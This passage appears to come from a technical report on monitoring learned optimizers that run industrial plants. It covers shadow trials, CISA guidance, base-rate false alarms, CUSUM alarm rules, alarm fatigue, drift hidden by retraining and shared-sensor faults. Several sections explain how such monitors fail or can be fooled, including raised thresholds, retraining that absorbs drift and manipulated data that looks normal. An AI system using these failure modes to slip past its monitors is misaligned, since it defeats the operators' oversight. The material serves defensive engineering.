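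Shadow mode can also help with the problem of calibrating a monitor on operators' past actions. An optimizer that made one proposal every five minutes would produce about 17,000 in two months. Engineers could count how many the monitor would reject and inspect them before any reached the equipment. They could also find missing sensor data, slow calculations and conflicting constraints.

The shadow trial cannot test how the plant would respond to proposals that are never carried out. In the earlier load-and-flow example, the old controller would keep matching flow to load, so the ten models would predict every observed temperature correctly, and their shared error about flow would remain undetected even after months. CERN's existing rules usually hold the chillers' outlet temperature constant all year, so a shadow trial there would provide little evidence about the effect of changing it. When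 records were insufficient for modelling, Monteiro and colleagues ran equipment in specific configurations to collect the missing measurements.

The logged proposals also respond to states that the old controller produced. If the plant had carried out the first proposal, the next state would have been different, and every later proposal might have been too. A shadow trial therefore can't show whether small errors would build up over a day.

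### Replay and advice

Wu, Cao and Cao (2025), in *Online Learning Control Strategies for Industrial Processes*, ran a similar trial on records from a cigarette factory. The process moistens and heats tobacco in a rotating drum. At each step in 16 recorded batches, their controller proposed settings and its own model predicted the result. They compared the predictions with the recorded results, using an index that rises as a quantity stays closer to the middle of its permitted range. The index was higher for the predicted temperature and moisture than for the recorded values.

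This comparison favours the controller even if its proposals change nothing, because predictions omit much of the random variation in real measurements. If half the variance in a well-centred measurement is unpredictable, perfectly predicting the other half raises the index by 41% without any change in settings. Using the model's predictions for the recorded settings as the baseline would remove this advantage, but it would still not test how the model responds to new settings.

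Wu and colleagues include a check on unfamiliar state-action pairs. The controller finds past moments with similar states, averages the operators' settings and allows only a limited deviation from each average. The limit widens as the model becomes more certain. This check could reject a low flow at a high load that fixed limits would allow. In the replay, however, they centred the limits on the operators' actual settings at each moment, so the trial did not test the search for similar states.

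*Explainable Wastewater Digital Twins* (2026) proposes screening control actions in shadow mode before making any change to a treatment plant. Its checks prevented 93 of 187 cases in which a model would have wrongly approved an action as safe for nitrous oxide emissions. The screening would still need another safeguard to catch the other 94.

Operators can learn more if they carry out some of the proposals. The chemical company ENEOS Materials did this at a distillation column in Japan, according to Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*, an article sponsored by ENEOS's technology partner, Yokogawa. For six months, operators reviewed the controller's recommendations for two valves and manually entered the ones they accepted. The controller then ran the column itself for 35 days without a manual takeover or off-specification product, and has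 since been in routine use for more than four years. Rule-based limits, alarms and emergency interlocks remained active throughout.

The six months of advice showed how the column responded to the proposals that operators accepted. Operators are probably more likely to reject unfamiliar proposals than familiar ones, so the column's response to the most unusual proposals may still have been unknown when the controller took over.

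Switching a controller on and off measures its average effect directly. Abitbol, Aghion and colleagues (2026), in *Green AI in Industry*, studied learned control of aeration at 164 French wastewater plants. They compared operation with and without the system, using its staggered introduction and unplanned interruptions such as lost connections. Full-time use reduced electricity consumption by 5.4%, and the treated water was no worse. This is much better evidence of savings than a shadow trial, but an average over weeks of operation can easily hide a few bad responses to unusual settings.

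## The control room: turning a monitor's score into an alarm that operators can act on

A controller that has passed its tests still needs a monitor while it runs, and somebody has to respond when that monitor raises an alarm. In December 2025, nine agencies from seven countries published advice for the owners of critical infrastructure. They include the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the Australian Signals Directorate. CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) covers the computers that monitor and control physical equipment. The agencies ask owners and operators to:

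- log the inputs and outputs of every AI component, so that engineers can trace its decisions later
- establish a known good state, or thresholds for safe behaviour, so that staff can tell when to restore the system from a backup
- set thresholds at which the plant returns to non-AI control
- move from fixed limits towards anomaly detection as their processes mature
- know how often the system gives false positives and false negatives, and compare the false positives with the base rate of true ones.

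The guidance is voluntary and prescribes no particular detector. Its monitoring example uses a statistical test to look for outliers in predicted downtime, in a system that recommends maintenance and can only read plant data. A test on a single number works much like a limit check, so the example gives engineers little help with unusual combinations of settings.

The agencies also advise against letting AI control equipment without a human in the loop. An optimizer that runs every five minutes makes 288 proposals a day, probably too many for a person to review carefully. A monitor can pick out the few that need attention, but this helps only if operators have reason to take its alarms seriously.

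### Why most alarms are false

The base rate is the share of proposals that are truly anomalous. Suppose it is 1 in 1,000, and the monitor catches 95% of these and raises a false alarm on 1% of normal proposals. Over 100 days, the optimizer makes 28,800 proposals. About 29 are anomalous, and the monitor catches 27 of them. It also raises 288 false alarms, or about three a day. Only 27 of the 315 alarms, about 9%, are true.

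A more sensitive monitor would hardly change this. Even if it caught every anomalous proposal, only 9% of its alarms would be true. Cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.1% would raise the share to 49%.

In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, Axelsson likewise concluded that the false-alarm rate limits the performance of software that looks for intruders in computer systems. In an earlier version, Axelsson (1999) estimated that such software needs a false-alarm rate of about 1 in 100,000, which would mean one false alarm a year for the plant monitor.

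Very low false-alarm rates are hard to establish. Conformal calibration needs at least 999 normal scores to set a threshold for a rate of 0.1%, and collecting them at one independent reading a day would take nearly three years.

The base rate also depends on the optimizer. If its search drifts into a region without data, 1 proposal in 10 might be anomalous. The same monitor would then raise about 30 alarms a day, and 91% of them would be true. The right response would be to switch the optimizer off and find out why it drifted, because answering the alarms one by one would not fix the cause.

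### How many alarms an operator can handle

The table shows some of the process industries' targets for alarm rates. *Lead Process Safety Metrics Alarm Rationalisation* (IChemE Safety Centre, 2021) takes them from two widely used documents, the standard ISA-18.2 and the engineering guide EEMUA 191.

| Measure, per operator console | Target | Poor |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of alarms in ten minutes | About 1 | More than 2 |
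| Highest number of alarms in any ten minutes | 10 or fewer | More than 20 |
| Share of time in an alarm flood | Under 1% | More than 2.5% |

An alarm flood is a period in which alarms arrive faster than the operator can deal with them, for example more than ten in ten minutes. The target for the average alarm rate allows the operator about ten minutes to assess an alarm, act and see the process recover. The EEMUA figures come from the third edition of the guide, which EEMUA replaced with a fourth in 2024 (see the contents list of EEMUA's *Alarm Systems*, 2024).

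A target of one alarm every ten minutes allows 144 a day, so a monitor that raises three false alarms a day uses only 2% of that limit. Fifty such monitors on one console would use all of it. Many control rooms have already been over the limit without them. The Energy Institute's *Alarm handling* (2011) compares the target of 144 with daily averages of 1,200 in oil and gas, 1,500 in petrochemicals and 2,000 in power generation.

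The timing of the monitor's alarms may matter more than their number. A plant in trouble is usually in an unfamiliar state, so a monitor that scores the state is likely to trigger just when operators already have other alarms to deal with.

The operator can also respond wrongly. According to *Control systems*, by the UK's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), safety engineers typically assume an operator fails to take the correct action 1 time in 10. With exceptional care in alarm design, training and review, the figure may fall to 1 in 100. At the typical rate, a monitor that catches 95% of anomalous proposals leads to the right action for 86% of them. Improving the monitor to 99% raises this to 89%, while reducing operator failures to 1 in 100 instead raises it to 94%.

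### Waiting for the score to persist

A common way to reduce false alarms is to require k high scores within n steps before raising an alarm. With the 1% false-alarm rate and independent scores, requiring two high scores in three steps cuts false alarms from about three a day to one every 17 days.

Real scores are often correlated over time, which weakens the rule. If half of all high scores are followed by another high score, at least half of the false alarms remain.

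The rule also misses brief anomalies. If an optimizer makes one strange proposal and then returns to normal, the rule can trigger only if a nearby normal proposal also scores high. The detection rate for these isolated proposals falls from 95% to about 4%.

A cumulative sum, the method that DEXTER+C used in the simulated tasks, takes account of the size of each score as well as the number of high ones. Let yₜ be the score at step t, measured in standard deviations above its normal mean. The sum is

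Cₜ = max(0, Cₜ₋₁ + yₜ − k)

and the monitor raises an alarm when C exceeds a threshold h. This k is an allowance subtracted at every step, usually half the size of the shift that the engineer wants to detect. A second sum tracks shifts in the other direction.

The textbook chapter *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II* gives an example with k = 0.5 and h = 5. The data are random numbers whose mean rises by 1.3 standard deviations after the seventh reading.

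| Reading | y | C |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.50 | 0.14 |
| 8 | 1.95 | 1.59 |
| 9 | 1.89 | 2.99 |
| 10 | 1.86 | 4.35 |
| 11 | 1.14 | 4.98 |
| 12 | 1.43 | 5.91, alarm |

No single reading comes near three standard deviations, the usual limit for a plain control chart, but the sum passes its threshold five readings after the shift.

The chapter also compares the average number of readings before each method raises an alarm. With one reading every five minutes, the averages are:

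| Shift in the mean | Plain limit of three standard deviations | Cumulative sum |
|---|---|---|
| None (false alarm) | 31 hours | 39 hours |
| 0.5 standard deviations | 13 hours | 3 hours |
| 1 standard deviation | 3 hours 39 minutes | 52 minutes |
| 3 standard deviations | 10 minutes | 13 minutes |
| 5 standard deviations | 5 minutes | 8 minutes |

The cumulative sum detects small shifts much faster and large ones slightly slower, so engineers often run both. These figures assume independent, normally distributed readings. Many monitor scores, including T², have a longer upper tail than a normal distribution, so an engineer would have to set h from the plant's own data.

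Replacing a plain limit reduces false alarms, but adding a rule to it increases them. An engineer who keeps the three-standard-deviation limit and also raises an alarm after several consecutive readings on one side of the mean catches small shifts sooner but gets many more false alarms.

Neither a k-in-n rule nor a cumulative sum is suitable for a veto on its own, because waiting for more evidence can let the first bad action through. If the sum starts at zero, a proposal five standard deviations above normal raises it only to 4.5, which is below the threshold, so the equipment carries it out. Both methods are better suited to slow changes such as scale in a pipe, for which averaged scores also worked well in the simulated benchmark.

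A cumulative sum can, however, help when operators switch a learned controller back on after a fault. Starting the sum at h/2 instead of zero cuts the average time to detect a one-standard-deviation shift from 52 minutes to 32, but shortens the average time between false alarms only from 39 hours to 36. This makes the monitor more sensitive when an incomplete repair is most likely to show.

### Separate levels for warnings and vetoes

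A monitor can use a lower threshold for warnings and a higher one for vetoes. In the first section's example of two correlated settings, 1% of normal proposals have a T² above 9.21 and 0.1% have one above 13.8. If the monitor warns at 9.21 and vetoes at 13.8, normal proposals cause about three alerts a day and two vetoes a week. However, a proposal that scores between the two thresholds still goes ahead unless an operator steps in within the five minutes.

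The statistics page *CUSUMMean Exp* suggests three alert levels for a cumulative sum: one for heightened attention, one for an investigation and one for an immediate response. Its default thresholds give a false alert every 20, 50 and 100 readings on average. With a reading every five minutes, that would be about 14, 6 and 3 false alerts a day. This is far too many for a control room, so an engineer would have to raise all three thresholds.

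Where keeping the previous settings for five minutes has almost no downside, the software can instead veto first, at 9.21, and call the operator only if vetoes persist. Operators then get fewer interruptions, but they may not notice that the optimizer is often idle, so somebody has to review the log. Where holding the old settings could be dangerous, as in a reactor that is heating up, a veto needs a higher threshold and a better fallback. Operators also need a way to overrule the software, as they had in Google's data centres.

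### Naming the settings

ABB's *Alarm Management* (2021) cites IEC 62682, the international alarm standard, which defines an alarm as indicating a malfunction, deviation or abnormal condition that requires a timely response. HSE's *Why is alarm management an issue?* refers to a "defined response" that operators must have time to carry out. A message such as "T² = 80" meets neither condition, because the operator can't tell from it what is wrong or what to do.

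The first section's proposal (2, −2) combines a high pump speed with a small valve opening. Because the two settings have a correlation of 0.9, a valve at −2 usually goes with a pump speed near −1.8, with a standard deviation of 0.44. The proposed speed of 2 is 8.7 of those standard deviations too high. A useful alarm message would include the proposed pump speed and its normal range at this valve opening, both in the plant's own units, and the action that the software has taken.

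The message should name both the valve opening and the pump speed, because the distance alone can't show which one is wrong. The same calculation could start from the pump speed and show that the valve opening is 8.7 standard deviations too low. With 12 settings, an unusual combination may involve six of them, and a message that lists all six is hard to use. For scores from neural networks, software can only estimate each setting's contribution, so the message may name the wrong one.

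### Silenced alarms and raised thresholds

When false alarms become a nuisance, an engineer may raise the warning threshold, say from 9.21 to 13.8. Operators will notice that false alarms have fallen from three a day to two a week, but not that the proposal (0.75, −0.75), which has a T² of 11.25, now passes without a warning.

This example is hypothetical, but the people who write alarm standards clearly expect such changes. The targets ABB lists include zero unauthorised suppressions and zero unauthorised changes to an alarm's attributes. Engineers can measure how each change affects detection by rerunning the monitor on a fixed set of bad proposals after every change.

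Ships provide direct evidence that people disable alarms. Lloyd's Register's *How the maritime industry can address alarm fatigue* (2025) describes 40 million alarm events from 11 ships. One large cruise ship averaged 105 alarms an hour, though its engineering officers had estimated 22. During another observation, a watchkeeper silenced 34 of 42 alarms as repeating, irrelevant or illogical. Some crews physically bypassed alarm circuits, according to The Maritime Executive's *LR Incessant Shipboard Alarms Can Be Solved With Clear Safety Benefits*. In a survey reported in Maritime Professional's *Survey*, 24% of participants said that, because of frequent false alarms, they never or seldom switched on the alarm that checks whether the officer on watch is alert.

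Fixing the causes of nuisance alarms is safer than raising the threshold. Across the ships, the ten most frequent alarms made up nearly 39% of the total on average, and on one cruise ship, work on these alarms cut the total by 21% in the first week. For an OOD monitor, engineers can similarly group false alarms by the settings involved. If most come from one legitimate but rare mode, such as running with a chiller out for maintenance, they can add checked records of that mode to the training data instead of raising the threshold.

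### Approval by habit

In the base-rate example, an operator who dismisses every alarm is right 91% of the time. The IChemE Safety Centre warns that operators who get too many alarms in normal conditions stop believing them and habitually ignore them.

The 1994 explosion at the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, shows how dangerous too many alarms can be. After lightning upset the process, alarms arrived every two to three seconds. Two operators faced 275 alarms in the last 10 minutes before the explosion (IChemE Safety Centre) or the last 11 (Human Factors 101's *Alarm management*). They cancelled alarms as a nuisance without necessarily recognising what the alarms meant. Meanwhile, a vessel was filling with liquid, and it eventually overfilled. The explosion injured 26 people.

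Neither Milford Haven nor the ship studies involved a learned optimizer, so applying their lesson to the approval of AI proposals is an inference. But the conditions for approval by habit are similar if nearly every flagged proposal turns out to be harmless. CISA also warns that operators who rely heavily on AI may miss safety information that the AI missed, and may lose the skills to run the plant by hand.

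Software can limit the damage by treating no answer within the five minutes as a refusal and keeping the plant at its current settings, provided they are safe to hold. This stops a proposal from going ahead by default, but it doesn't stop an operator from clicking "approve" without reading. Engineers could measure that habit by occasionally inserting known bad proposals that the software will never execute, and recording how often operators reject them.

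### Retraining that absorbs drift

CISA lists drift as a risk and recommends continuously updating models with new data. Updating the monitor in the same way can hide the drift, though this too is an inference without a documented case to support it.

Suppose scale in a pipe shifts a reading by 0.02 standard deviations a day, and engineers refit the monitor every night on the last 30 days of data. Those data are on average about 15 days old, so today's reading is typically only 0.3 standard deviations from "normal", however long the drift continues. Readings cross a limit of three standard deviations 0.4% of the time instead of 0.3%, an increase nobody is likely to notice. After a year, though, the reading has moved 7.3 standard deviations from where it began.

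The optimizer can cause the same problem. If the monitor passes a slightly unusual proposal, the plant carries it out and the result enters the records. The next version of the monitor then treats the proposal as familiar and may pass one that is a little more unusual.

A second copy of the monitor, fitted once to data from a period when engineers had checked the plant, would reveal both kinds of drift. That data could serve as the known good state that the agencies ask for. The hotel controller's designers similarly compared each new policy with the building's original controller. The fixed copy will also raise alarms after legitimate changes, such as a new pump. Someone then has to decide whether to update the reference, and should log the decision.

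### Sensors shared by the optimizer and the monitor

If the optimizer and the monitor read the same faulty sensor, the monitor may give an abnormal action a normal score. In the first section's example of cooling load and water flow, suppose the load sensor sticks at its average value, 0, while the true load rises to 2. The optimizer proposes an average flow, also 0. The monitor then scores the pair (0, 0) and gets a T² of 0, the lowest possible value. The true pair, (2, 0), has a T² of 21, more than twice the threshold of 9.21.

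Koelemij (2026) also relies on reasoning, informed by 45 years in process automation. In *Why Protecting the AI Is Not the Same as Protecting the Process*, he argues that an AI system should never be both optimizer and protector, because sensors, controllers and operators can all be wrong. Running the monitor as separate software on a separate computer does not make it independent if it gets its data through the same wire as the optimizer.

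An independent measurement can remove this dependence. CISA recommends training operators to check AI outputs against other sources, such as vibration or temperature sensors, voltage readings and their own senses. At one of BCOOLER's sites, the sensor in the shared pipe disagreed with some chillers' own sensors by 2°F. A monitor using only the chillers' readings would not have had that evidence. Extra sensors cost money, and each pair that disagrees can add another nuisance alarm, so a plant could reserve them for the few measurements whose errors would do the most harm.

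Deliberately manipulated data can also look normal to a monitor. Koelemij therefore wants shutdown logic and other independent protection to remain outside the authority of AI and optimization systems.
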